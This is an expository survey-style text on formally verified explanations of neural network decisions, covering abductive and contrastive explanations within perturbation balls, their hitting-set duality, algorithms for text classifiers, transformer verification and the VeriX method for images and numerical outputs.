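At ε = 0.8, the loop's first step fails because freeing feature 1 lets x₁ fall to 0.2, and 4 × 0.2 is less than 2. The loop fixes feature 1 again and frees the other two, since {1} is sufficient up to ε = 1. It returns {1}, half the size of the set it found at ε = 0.45. The set {1} was also an explanation at 0.45, but the loop missed it by freeing feature 1 first.

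The same effect occurs in trained networks. In Huang and Marques-Silva's collision-avoidance experiment, seven of the 135 inputs got a smaller explanation at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 0.05, not counting the one input whose results contradict each other. For one of the seven, the loop kept four features at the smaller radius and two at the larger. The two-feature set must also be sufficient at the smaller radius, so the loop missed an explanation there with at most two features.

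To avoid such cases, a user who needs explanations at several radii can start with the largest and run the loop for each smaller radius on the set already found. The explanation then cannot grow as the radius shrinks, and the loop has fewer features to check. The drawback is that the slow queries at the largest radius come first.

### When the ball contains an adversarial example

The explanation of an ε-robust input is empty. Otherwise, the ball contains an adversarial example, and every explanation has at least one feature. A single ordinary robustness query, with all features free, therefore shows whether the explanation is empty. Huang and Marques-Silva's version of QuickXplain begins with this query.

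For the three-feature classifier, adversarial examples exist once ε exceeds 1/3. Fixing the features in any explanation leaves no adversarial examples in the region. Izza and colleagues therefore describe a distance-restricted explanation as an irreducible sufficient reason for the model not to have an adversarial example.

Adversarial examples also lead to contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that, when free to vary, allow the class to change. If x is an adversarial example for the input v, freeing the features in which they differ allows the class to change. This set of features may not be minimal, but it contains a contrastive explanation. To find one, we can fix the features at their values in v one at a time, keeping each fixed if the class can still change.

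The published statements of the converse are too strong. When a set of features allows the class to change, the definition guarantees only that some adversarial example within ε changes no features outside the set. The 2023 report claims that x is an adversarial example whenever the features it changes form such a set. For the three-feature classifier with the l₁ norm and ε = 1, the point (0.9, 1, 1) is a counterexample. It changes only feature 1, which is enough to change the class at (0, 1, 1), but (0.9, 1, 1) still has class 1. The 2024 paper claims only that some adversarial example lies no further from v than x does, and Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) repeat this claim in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*. The same point refutes it, since no input within 0.1 of v has class 0.

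For unrestricted explanations, the corresponding link uses the l₀ norm. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the sets of changed features must be minimal but need not be the smallest possible.

### Each kind of explanation determines the other

A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one feature with every set in the family. It is minimal if it stops being a hitting set when it loses any feature. Huang and Marques-Silva proved the following for any fixed norm and radius:

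The explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

The proof shows that the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. Suppose a sufficient set X shared no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Some counterexample in the ball changes only features in Y, so it would match v on X, which contradicts the sufficiency of X.

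Conversely, suppose H hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then the class can change while the features in H stay fixed. If we start with all the features outside H and remove the unnecessary ones in turn, we reach a contrastive explanation that H does not hit, which is a contradiction. The sufficient sets and the hitting sets are therefore the same, so the minimal ones are too. The second statement follows in the same way with the roles exchanged.

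At ε = 0.45, the contrastive explanations of the three-feature classifier are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Changing features 1 and 2 flips the prediction at (0.55, 1.45, 1), where 4x₁ = 2.2 is less than x₂ + x₃ = 2.45. Changing features 1 and 3 flips it at (0.55, 1, 1.45) for the same reason. Freeing x₁ alone is not enough, because 4x₁ is at least 2.2 and x₂ + x₃ stays at 2. Freeing only x₂ and x₃ is not enough either, because their sum is at most 2.9 and 4x₁ stays at 4.

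Feature 1 is in both contrastive explanations, so {1} is a minimal hitting set. A hitting set without feature 1 needs both 2 and 3, which gives {2, 3}, the other explanation in the table. Conversely, a set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain feature 1 and at least one of 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, the contrastive explanations. Between radius 1 and 2 the two families swap, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, and the explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

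The duality also holds for an ε-robust input. Such an input has no contrastive explanations, so their only minimal hitting set is the empty set, which is the only abductive explanation. Conversely, no set can share a feature with the empty explanation, so there can be no contrastive explanation.

Contrastive explanations can also disappear as ε grows, although the 2023 report states that they persist. At ε = 0.8, {1, 2} and {1, 3} still allow the class to change, but neither is minimal any more, because freeing feature 1 is enough. The report proves only that a set that allows the class to change still does so at a larger ε. Unlike an abductive explanation, which disappears when it stops being sufficient, a contrastive explanation disappears when freeing one of its proper subsets becomes enough to change the class.

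### From all inputs to one ball

The result goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, which relates a system's possible faults to the conflicts between its expected and observed behavior. The first version applied to machine learning did not concern any particular input.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) considers minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a given class for every input that has them, and minimal sets that guarantee a different class. It proves that any set of the first kind and any set of the second assign different values to at least one feature. In one example, which predicts whether a customer will wait for a table, that feature is how full the restaurant is. The customer waits if the restaurant has some patrons and the estimated wait is at most an hour, and does not wait if the restaurant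 is expensive and is either empty or full.

They also tested the result on networks that tell a 5 from a 6, using images with only black and white pixels. For one image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and fixed the rest. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel. The only set of values that guaranteed a 6 made all 20 pixels white.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) considered a single input instead of all inputs. They defined an explanation as a set of the input's own features, and replaced the set that guarantees another class with a contrastive explanation. This is a weaker requirement, because only some change to the features allowed to vary must alter the class, not every change. To prove how the two kinds of explanation are related, they combined the input's values with the negated prediction to get a contradictory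 set of constraints. Explanations are the minimal sets of values that keep the contradiction, and contrastive explanations are the minimal sets whose removal resolves it. Reiter's theory had already related these two kinds of sets.

The distance-restricted version further limits the result to a ball around the input. It treats the distance clause, like the negated prediction, as a constraint that always applies. The rest of the argument does not change. When the ball contains every input, the result is again the 2020 theorem.

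The duality can also expose a missing explanation. One example in the 2020 paper is about predicting whether a user reads or skips a post. The user skips long posts, reads short ones that start a new thread, and reads short follow-ups only if the author is known. For a short post that starts a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {length, thread} as the only explanation. But the contrastive explanations, {length} and {thread, author}, have a second minimal hitting set, {length, author}. This set is also sufficient, because the user reads every short post by a known author.

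### Listing all the explanations

A single run of the deletion loop returns one explanation and gives no sign of how many others exist. The duality makes it possible to list them all. The 2019 paper gives an algorithm for explanations that do not depend on an input, and the same procedure works inside a ball if the verifier's queries include the distance clause:

1. Find a smallest set that hits all the contrastive explanations found so far and does not contain an explanation already found.
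2. Ask the verifier whether this set is sufficient. If it is, record it as an explanation.
3. If it is not, reduce the counterexample to a contrastive explanation and record that instead.
4. Repeat until no such set exists.

On the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45, the search takes four rounds:

| Candidate | Verifier's result | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| the empty set | counterexample | contrastive explanation {1, 3} |
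| {1} | class holds | explanation {1} |
| {3} | counterexample | contrastive explanation {1, 2} |
| {2, 3} | class holds | explanation {2, 3} |

The first explanation this search finds is always a minimum one. Every sufficient set must hit all the contrastive explanations, so none can be smaller than the smallest set that hits those found so far. A user who wants only a minimum explanation can stop there. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this approach is often more efficient than computing a minimum explanation directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern optimization solvers can do it in practice.

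To list all the explanations, Izza and colleagues recommend MARCO, a standard algorithm for listing the minimal contradictory parts of a set of constraints. The number of explanations can be exponential in the number of features, and any algorithm needs at least one call to the verifier for each. In the worst case, the 2019 algorithm may also have to list all the contrastive explanations.

Izza and Marques-Silva try to compute each contrastive explanation faster. They first check whether the ball contains an adversarial example. If it does, they search only the features that this example changes. They use binary search instead of testing the features one by one, and run several verifier calls in parallel.

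## How does the method work on text?

In the examples so far, each feature was a single number. For text, La Malfa and colleagues treat each word as one feature. Fixing or freeing a word does the same to all d numbers in its embedding. In their experiments d is 5, so a 25-word text has 25 features but gives the network 125 numbers.

### A region around each word

The simplest region for a word w with vector x_w is a ball:

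> B(w) = {x : ‖x − x_w‖ₚ ≤ ε}

Each free word moves independently within its own ball of radius ε. Under l∞, the combined region is the same as one ball of radius ε around the whole text. Under l₂, it is larger than that ball. For example, if 20 free words each move by ε, the whole text moves by √20 · ε, or about 4.5ε.

In an image, ε is a change in brightness, but it has no such plain meaning for a word, because a step of 0.05 may reach several other words or none. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used a second kind of region, the k-nearest-neighbor box, in most of their experiments. It is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the k word vectors closest to x_w, including x_w itself.

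Suppose that each word's vector has two numbers and that "great" lies at (0, 0), "fine" at (0.1, 0.3) and "superb" at (0.4, 0.1). If these are the three words closest to "great", counting "great" itself, the box for k = 3 runs from 0 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0 to 0.3 in the second. Its corner (0.4, 0.3) matches no word. The box can also contain a word that is not among the closest three. If "dull" lies at (0.35, 0.28), it is further from "great" than "superb" is, but still inside the box.

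The box is continuous, although Wu and colleagues describe this space of changes as discrete because it starts from a finite set of words. The verifier has to prove that the class holds at every point in the box, including points between words, so the guarantee is stronger than one about replacement words alone. With 20 free words and k = 25, a single proof covers about 9 × 10²⁷ texts. But a counterexample may match no text, and the method then keeps a word fixed even though no real replacement would change the class. An explanation can therefore contain more words than a reader who cares only about real texts would need.

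La Malfa and colleagues accept the empty space in the box because a box gives every number its own interval, which verifiers handle efficiently. A tighter shape around the k vectors would contain less empty space but take longer to check.

The box for a larger k contains the box for a smaller k, so the results about growing radii also hold as k grows. Unlike a ball of fixed radius, the box is small where words lie close together and large where they are far apart.

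La Malfa and colleagues trained the word vectors on the sentiment task itself, which places words that indicate the same class close together. The closest words to "dreadful" will therefore tend to be other negative words, but not always synonyms.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of vectors and actual language. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences. They also found that smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences of the same class. As an alternative, they represent each sentence as one vector and draw a box around a sentence and its rephrasings. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen sentences.

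Rephrasing a sentence can change its meaning. In one case, the original was a question about whether the other party in a chat was human, and a language model rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If a verified region contains the rephrased sentence, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

### Costs and the formula

La Malfa and colleagues look for a minimum explanation, not just a minimal one. Each word w has a positive cost, and the method finds a sufficient set E with the lowest total:

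> minimize the sum of cost(w) over all w in E, such that E is sufficient.

Unequal costs can change which explanation is the minimum. The three-feature classifier of Huang and Marques-Silva has two explanations at ε = 0.45 under l∞, {1} and {2, 3}. With equal costs, {1} is the minimum. If feature 1 has cost 3 and the others have cost 1 each, the minimum is {2, 3}, with a total cost of 2 rather than 3. A minimum explanation is always minimal too, because every cost is positive and dropping an unnecessary word would lower the total.

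To compute such explanations with existing algorithms, La Malfa and colleagues rewrite the problem as an ordinary abductive one. Let N be the constraints that describe the network, and let ŷ stand for "the output is the current class". An unrestricted explanation is a cheapest set of word values that entails

> N → ŷ.

Now let B stand for "every word's vector lies in its region". The restricted explanation is a cheapest set of word values that entails

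> (B ∧ N) → ŷ.

B is false outside the regions, so the implication is true there whatever the network outputs. An algorithm that finds optimal explanations for an arbitrary formula therefore needs no other change.

### Two exact algorithms

The first algorithm uses the hitting-set procedure for listing all explanations but stops at the first sufficient set. In each round, it tests a minimum-weight hitting set instead of a smallest one.

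On the text networks this often failed to finish, especially with large regions. A counterexample that changes ten words says only that one of those ten must be fixed, which excludes few candidates. One that changes two words excludes many more. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added a search for sparse attacks, which are counterexamples that change few words:

1. Choose a number of words to change, and generate random attacks on that many of the free words.
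2. Move the chosen vectors in the direction that the network's gradient indicates, without leaving their regions.
3. Among the attacks that change the class, keep the most effective one.
4. Lower the number of words by one and repeat, until the attacks fail or the budget runs out.

This search needs no proofs, but the verifier still has to prove that the final set is sufficient.

The second algorithm computes a minimum satisfying assignment, which is a partial assignment of values, with the smallest total weight, that makes a formula true however the remaining variables are set. It does this by looking for the set of words with the largest total weight that can all be free at once. The remaining words form the explanation. The algorithm picks a word and explores two branches, one where the word is free and one where it is fixed. It abandons a branch when the words still available could not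 produce a set with more weight than the best found so far. A step called shrinking also removes every candidate that cannot be free together with the words already freed, because freeing more words could not make such a candidate acceptable.

On the three-feature classifier at ε = 0.45, the second branch can find a smaller explanation than the deletion loop. With equal costs, the algorithm might first free feature 1, since {2, 3} is sufficient. Neither feature 2 nor feature 3 can then also be freed, so shrinking removes both from the candidates. The deletion loop would stop here and return {2, 3}. Branch and bound goes back and fixes feature 1 instead. Features 2 and 3 are then both candidates, enough to beat a single free feature, and they can be free together, so the result is {1}.

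Neither algorithm is always faster. La Malfa and colleagues give times in seconds for a few short texts, with a limit of two hours:

| Text begins | ε | Hitting sets | With sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious" | 0.05 | 88 | 8.7 | 48 |
| "this one is not nearly" | 0.05 | 115 | 10.5 | 0.44 |
| "this one is baaaaad" | 0.05 | timeout | 79 | 0.79 |
| "so your entire day" | 0.1 | timeout | 1,521 | 0.44 |
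| "I just seen ur tweetz" | 0.05 | timeout | 159 | 931 |

They chose these texts to illustrate the benefit of the attacks, so the gains may not be typical. The algorithms' starting points help explain the differences. The hitting-set method starts with no fixed words and may need many rounds to build up a long explanation. Branch and bound starts by assuming that any word could be free, and shrinking can rule out most of these candidates at once if few words can be free.

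### What the experiments found

La Malfa and colleagues tested the method on three collections of texts that express positive or negative opinions: sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Twitter messages, and longer film reviews from IMDB. They selected 40 texts from each, half positive and half negative. The texts are not a random sample, because they deliberately included strongly worded texts and difficult ones, such as those with double negations. The SST and Twitter texts had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB texts had 25 to 100.

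The networks had three to six layers, up to about 20,000 parameters, and test accuracies between 69% and 89%. Some were fully connected, and others were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filter along the text. Two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify, handled the queries. Marabou was fast on the fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for the convolutional ones. Neurify, which is based on symbolic intervals, worked better on those.

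For ε-balls, the averages rise steeply with the radius:

| ε | Words in the explanation | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 s | 64 ± 64 s |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 s | 340 ± 335 s |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 s | 3,563 ± 3,536 s |

The upper end of the range for the number of words is ten at every radius, as in the ten-word review that needed all its words at ε = 0.1. The lower end rises from none to one to five. The spread of the times almost equals their average. Two texts, one easy and one hard, would produce this pattern, as would a calculation that reports the middle of a range. The table therefore supports the direction of the change but gives little information about a typical text.

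On a network with 50 input words, the computation timed out for some radii and produced no explanation. Such cases led La Malfa and colleagues to use boxes for most of their results. They found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and the verifier ran faster with boxes. With k = 25, they could explain reviews on a fully connected network with 100 input words, the largest they solved.

La Malfa and colleagues also used explanations to examine mistakes. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation contained "not", and they concluded that the network had taken the word as a negative signal instead of recognizing the double negation. For less accurate networks, the explanations sometimes contained words such as "film" and "and", which seem irrelevant to sentiment. These observations come from a few texts, and the same decision may have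 another explanation of equal cost with different words.

### How often are Anchors explanations sufficient?

On text, Anchors uses a language model to replace the words it has not selected. The probability that the class stays the same is the anchor's precision. A set that is sufficient over some region has a precision of exactly 1 for any replacements within that region. La Malfa and colleagues tested how often the reverse holds, using boxes with k = 15 for the fully connected networks and k = 25 for the convolutional ones:

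| Network | Texts | Average precision | Provably sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With 40 texts, 12.5% is five anchors. Part of the gap is expected, because precision is an average while sufficiency allows no exceptions. La Malfa and colleagues still found the result surprising, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors considers.

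The comparison is less direct than that argument makes it seem. The language model proposes only real words, while the boxes also contain points between words, so they include points that Anchors never samples. An anchor fails the test if any point in the box changes the class, even if that point does not match a text, so the percentages do not show how many anchors would fail for actual replacement words. La Malfa and colleagues also say that Anchors was not designed to give this kind of guarantee.

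### Forcing words in and keeping words out

An include constraint can repair such an anchor. It requires the explanation to contain a given set of words, and the method then adds the lowest-cost set of further words that makes the explanation sufficient. If all words have equal cost, this is the smallest possible addition. A solution always exists because the entire text is sufficient and contains any words the user chooses.

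An exclude constraint instead forbids certain words. La Malfa and colleagues apply it without changing the algorithm by giving each forbidden word a cost higher than the total for all permitted words. If the lowest-cost explanation contains a forbidden word, every sufficient set contains at least one.

The method can test for bias. Suppose some words, such as people's names, should not affect how a review is classified. A decision is called biased if changing only these protected words, within their regions, can change the class. The test uses a theorem that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient set includes at least one protected word.

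To prove it, let U be the set of all unprotected words. If the decision is biased, some counterexample changes only protected words, so U is not sufficient. Any other set that avoids the protected words is a subset of U and fixes fewer words, so it is not sufficient either. Conversely, if no set that avoids the protected words is sufficient, then U is not sufficient. Some counterexample therefore keeps every unprotected word of the original text and has a different class, which is the definition of bias.

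The proof also shows that a single sufficiency check, with all the unprotected words fixed and the protected words free, is enough to tell whether a decision is biased. This is one of the easier checks because few words are free. The full search is necessary only if the user also wants to see an optimal explanation.

One text that La Malfa and colleagues tested was "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". At ε = 0.05, the explanation contained seven of the ten words, including "Derrida", and every sufficient set of words included that name. The same was true of names in two film reviews, one tested with k = 27 and the other with k = 375. Each result depends on the perturbation region used, and a changed vector in that region need not correspond to another name, or to any word.

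### Transformers and larger models

Most current language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks in these experiments. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each word contributes to the processing of the others. To compute these weights, the network multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so the result is not piecewise linear even if all the other units are ReLUs. A verifier can still enclose each product between flat surfaces. If q lies between q₁ and q₂, and r between r₁ and r₂, then

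> qr ≤ r₂q + q₁r − q₁r₂ and qr ≤ r₁q + q₂r − q₂r₁.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two bounds and adjust the mixture for each product until the proof succeeds or the attempt ends. They tested sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. On the six-layer networks, they verified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. But finding the largest verifiable radius for a six-layer SST network took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the earlier method.

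In each of these tests, only one word could move. This matches the first check of the deletion loop, where every other word is still fixed. A full explanation would need at least one check per word, and later checks would have to cover many free words at once. Liu and colleagues' definition allows any chosen group of words to move, so their verifier could in principle run these checks. Because the verifier is sound but incomplete, it could prove that a set of words is sufficient but not that the set is minimal. Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as being at a very early stage and acknowledge that a ball around a word may contain few meaningful words.

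Certificates for larger models cover smaller changes. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and let all the words move at once. Their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token (a word or part of a word), so these regions contain no alternative text. The certificates also describe behavior inside the model, not a set of words that guarantees its output. For example, they show that an attention head, a unit that assigns weights to tokens, keeps giving the most weight to the same token. Earlier research had assigned the same role to two heads in the first layer, but at a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head's behavior on all 60 test sentences and the other's on only one. For deeper layers, part of the error bound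 comes from sampling with a safety margin, which is weaker than a complete proof.

Checking a finite list of texts avoids the problem of empty regions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check a small circuit that closes quotation marks in a modified model the size of GPT-2. The guarantee concerns which internal connections matter on 1,280 specified prompts, and the work explicitly does not attempt to verify language models from input to output. By contrast, De Palma and colleagues have computed verified explanations for image networks with hundreds of thousands of activations.

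Other methods for large text models do not prove that an explanation holds throughout a region. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes how to train networks, including language classifiers, to output a small set of sufficient features with each prediction. One option is to mask the remaining words, which tests a single alternative text instead of a continuous region. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) covers models up to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger language model, but treats the measured stability of its explanations as mainly descriptive.

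Weinbauer (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, sets the stricter requirement that the selected part of an input ensure the label by itself. On most of the language, protein and molecule datasets tested, no method could meet this requirement for every input.

Sampling works on models of any size, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start with only the selected tokens visible and measure how often the prediction stays the same when they reveal a few of the hidden tokens. They applied this to RoBERTa, a widely used transformer, on six sets of Twitter messages. By their formula, 185 random samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, regardless of model size. Even if the prediction stays the same in every sample, other additions could still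 change it. With 29 samples, for example, they could make up as much as 10% of all possible additions, at 95% confidence.

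## How does VeriX explain images and numerical predictions?

VeriX treats each pixel as one feature. It uses plain balls because every point in a ball around an image is also an image, slightly brighter or darker in places, whereas most points in a region around a word match no text. VeriX also explains networks that predict a number instead of a class.

### The output tolerance

Let f be the network, x the input, A the fixed features and B the free ones. In the definition that Wu and colleagues use, A is sufficient if, for every x′ that agrees with x on A,

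> if ‖x_B − x′_B‖ₚ ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

The radius ε limits how much the input may change, and the tolerance δ limits how much the output may change in response. Raising ε reduces the number of sufficient feature sets, and raising δ increases it.

For a classifier, f(x) is the number of the predicted class, so δ has to be 0. A positive tolerance would treat classes 3 and 4 as nearly the same only because their numbers are close. For a numerical output, δ is in the same units as the output, and the verifier has to rule out both outputs above f(x) + δ and outputs below f(x) − δ.

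A small linear model shows what the tolerance does:

> f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄

Suppose every feature is 0.5, so the output is 4, and the ball has radius 0.1 in the l∞ norm. A free feature can move the output by up to its weight times 0.1. In the worst case all these shifts go in the same direction, so a set is sufficient exactly when the weights of the free features add up to at most δ/0.1.

| δ | Free weights may total | Explanations |
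|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 0.1 | 1 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} |
| 0.2 | 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4} |
| 0.4 | 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 0.8 | 8 | the empty set |

Only the ratio of δ to ε matters for this model, so halving the radius has the same effect as doubling the tolerance. A ReLU network behaves this way only if none of its units switches on or off within the ball.

### Why the order of the pixels matters

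VeriX computes explanations with the deletion loop, which here frees a pixel only if the verifier proves that the output stays within the tolerance.

In the linear model with δ = 0.4, if the loop starts with the smallest weights, it frees features 4, 3 and 2, whose weights total 4. It then has to keep feature 1, so the explanation is {1}. If it starts with feature 1, that feature alone uses up the tolerance, and the loop returns {2, 3, 4}. Both sets are minimal, but the second is three times as large.

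For a linear model under l∞, freeing features in order from the smallest weight to the largest always gives a minimum explanation, because it frees as many features as the tolerance allows. A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, so VeriX estimates each pixel's influence. It changes one pixel at a time, runs the network again and records how much the network's confidence in its prediction changes. VeriX then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. Ranking the pixels takes one run of the network per pixel and no proofs.

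For traffic signs, VeriX changes a pixel by setting it to 0, which Wu and colleagues call deletion. For handwritten digits, it replaces the pixel's brightness xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ, which they call reversal, because most background pixels are already 0 and deleting them would often change nothing.

A bad ranking can make an explanation larger or slower to compute, but not unsound, because the verifier still checks every step. One reason this ranking might be bad is that deleting a bright pixel changes it by almost its full range, even if the ball allows only 5%. Another is that reversal leaves a mid-gray pixel of 0.5 unchanged, so that pixel gets a sensitivity of zero no matter how much it influences the output. The ranking also changes pixels one at a time, while the later checks in the loop free hundreds at once. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*,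 say the old ranking is not ideal for explanations based on a ball. Their VeriX+ instead ranks pixels by bounds on the output within the ball.

### Digits and traffic signs

Wu and colleagues compared the sensitivity order with a random one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. The numbers are average sizes in pixels:

| Images | Pixels per image | Radius | Sensitivity order | Random order | Reduction |
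|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5% | 180.6 | 294.2 | 39% |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 0.5% | 357.0 | 383.5 | 7% |

The two rows use different networks and very different radii, so they do not show that signs are harder to explain than digits. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. A radius of 5% lets a stored value change by up to 12 steps, while a radius of 0.5% lets it change by only one. Even at the 0.5% radius, an average explanation of a traffic sign fixes about a third of the image.

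Wu and colleagues ran the loop with 100 random orders for each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sensitivity order almost always produced a smaller explanation than the random orders did, and often a much smaller one, so the averages for digits do not depend on a few unusual random orders.

The gain on traffic signs may be small because much smaller explanations don't exist or because the ranking fails to find them. The results from VeriX+ suggest that the ranking is weak, since its new order reduced the average explanation size on similar sign networks by more than a third. The new order made little difference on digits, and Wu and colleagues speculate that the original digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible. The similar sizes are weak evidence for this, because both rankings could miss the same smaller explanations. Settling the question would require a search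 for a minimum explanation.

The networks in these experiments were small. The digit network has two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and is 92.26% accurate. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose a simple one to see whether its explanations would still make sense. The sign network has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 ReLUs. It distinguishes only the ten most frequent of the 43 types of sign, with 93.83% accuracy.

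With so few ReLUs, a single check is usually fast, and most of the cost comes from the number of pixels. A digit needs 784 checks, each with up to nine rival classes, or as many as 7,056 queries in total. To measure how the time grows, Wu and colleagues trained three designs on each type of image, including pictures of a taxiway for which the network estimates a number. With a complete verifier and a radius of 3%, the average times per explanation were:

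| Network | Digits | Traffic signs | Taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 20 ReLUs | 161 s | 675 s | 115 s |
| Fully connected, 60 ReLUs | 616 s | 1,830 s | 387 s |
| Convolutional, 20 ReLUs | 4,957 s | 12,935 s | 8,815 s |

The slowest combination took more than three and a half hours per image. The convolutional networks were far slower than fully connected ones with three times as many ReLUs, probably because their convolutional layers add thousands of intermediate values to every query. Unlike on the fully connected networks, taxiway images took longer to explain than digits on the convolutional ones. A single taxiway check took 2.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for a digit check, which outweighed the advantage that taxiway images have no rival classes to check.

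For much larger networks, Wu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier. The resulting explanations are still guaranteed to hold within the perturbation ball, but some of the fixed pixels may be unnecessary.

### A counterfactual for every fixed pixel

When the loop fails to free a pixel, a complete verifier returns an image as a counterexample. VeriX keeps these images as counterfactuals, which show changes that would have led to another prediction. Producing them requires no extra computation.

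Each counterfactual must change the pixel being tested, because the verifier has already proved that the pixels freed earlier cannot change the output by themselves. It matches the original image on every other pixel in the explanation. An explanation with 180 pixels therefore comes with 180 different counterfactuals.

However, VeriX limited each check to 300 seconds. If a check times out, VeriX keeps the pixel without a counterfactual to show that it is necessary.

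The verifier returns the first counterexample it finds, which may change hundreds of pixels when a few would be enough. A user who wants a short list of what would have to be different has to reduce the changed pixels to a contrastive explanation, which will include the fixed pixel.

The counterfactuals for one image can belong to several classes. In one example, Wu and colleagues marked pixels in a digit's explanation whose counterfactuals the network classified as 8, 5 and 2. The user does not choose the class. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe VeriX as untargeted because any other class counts as a change, and they note that formal methods often default to the nearest class boundary. The queries could instead target one class. If the verifier checks only whether a "2" can become a "7", the loop returns pixels that rule out a 7 but may leave other classes possible.

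Counterfactuals are easy to misread at a small radius. Wu and colleagues say the pixels in the center of a "2" are fixed because turning them from black to white could make the digit an "8". But at ε = 5%, a black pixel can only reach a brightness of 0.05, which is still almost black, so the counterfactual that the network classifies as an "8" still looks like the original "2". It is an adversarial example, and it shows that the network's output is sensitive to those pixels.

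### Why explanations include the background

People would probably say they recognize a white "2" on a black background by its white strokes. VeriX explanations of digits also include many black pixels, often scattered across the image.

Wu and colleagues say that VeriX's explanations include background pixels because empty space carries information. A "2" has no stroke down the left side, where a "0" would have one, and changes to the pixels there or in the middle could lead to a "0" or a "3". Changes to the white pixels at the bottom could lead to a "7". To guarantee a "2", an explanation must rule out all these alternatives, so it has to fix some pixels because they are black. For the same reason, explanations of traffic signs with dark shapes on a white background, such as "road work" and "no passing", contain much of the white background inside the sign.

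The verifier also treats foreground and background pixels alike. Under l∞, every free pixel may change by up to the same ε, and only the effect on the output matters. In a fully connected network, every pixel, even in the corners, has its own weights into the first layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, and its explanations of digits are less scattered. The convolutional network's explanations of traffic signs mostly leave out the area around the sign.

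However, not every black pixel in an explanation has a special role. Suppose 100 background pixels each move the score by the same small amount, and the class is guaranteed to stay the same only if at most 60 of them are free. Every explanation must then fix exactly 40 of the 100, but any 40 will do, so the order of the loop alone determines which ones appear in the picture.

An experiment suggests that something like this happens in practice. Wu and colleagues ran the loop with random orders on a "priority road" sign and a digit "0", and looked for pixels common to all the explanations. None remained after six explanations of the sign and eight of the digit. They take this as a reason to use a sensible order. It also follows that no single pixel can change the class of either image within the ball, because by the duality between the two kinds of explanation, such a pixel would have to be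 in every explanation.

### Comparison with Anchors and LIME

Anchors divides an image into segments and chooses some of them as the explanation. In an example from Wu and colleagues, it divides an image of a "2" into three segments and would choose the two that contain the digit. This choice matches human intuition but ignores the background. The explanation also depends heavily on the segmentation. For a "keep right" sign photographed against strong light, part of the chosen area lay outside the sign.

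VeriX chooses single pixels, so it can leave out parts of a segment that Anchors would have to include whole. This alone tends to make its explanations smaller. Wu and colleagues report that VeriX+ produces much smaller explanations than both Anchors and LIME but takes more computing time. Such size comparisons depend partly on the units each method uses.

Wu and colleagues also tested anchors by keeping the chosen segments of an image, replacing the rest with other content, and checking whether the class stayed the same. They tested 100 anchors each for MNIST and GTSRB, and only 37 and 15, respectively, kept their class through 1,000 replacements. In one case, the network classified the segments chosen for a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence once the background was different.

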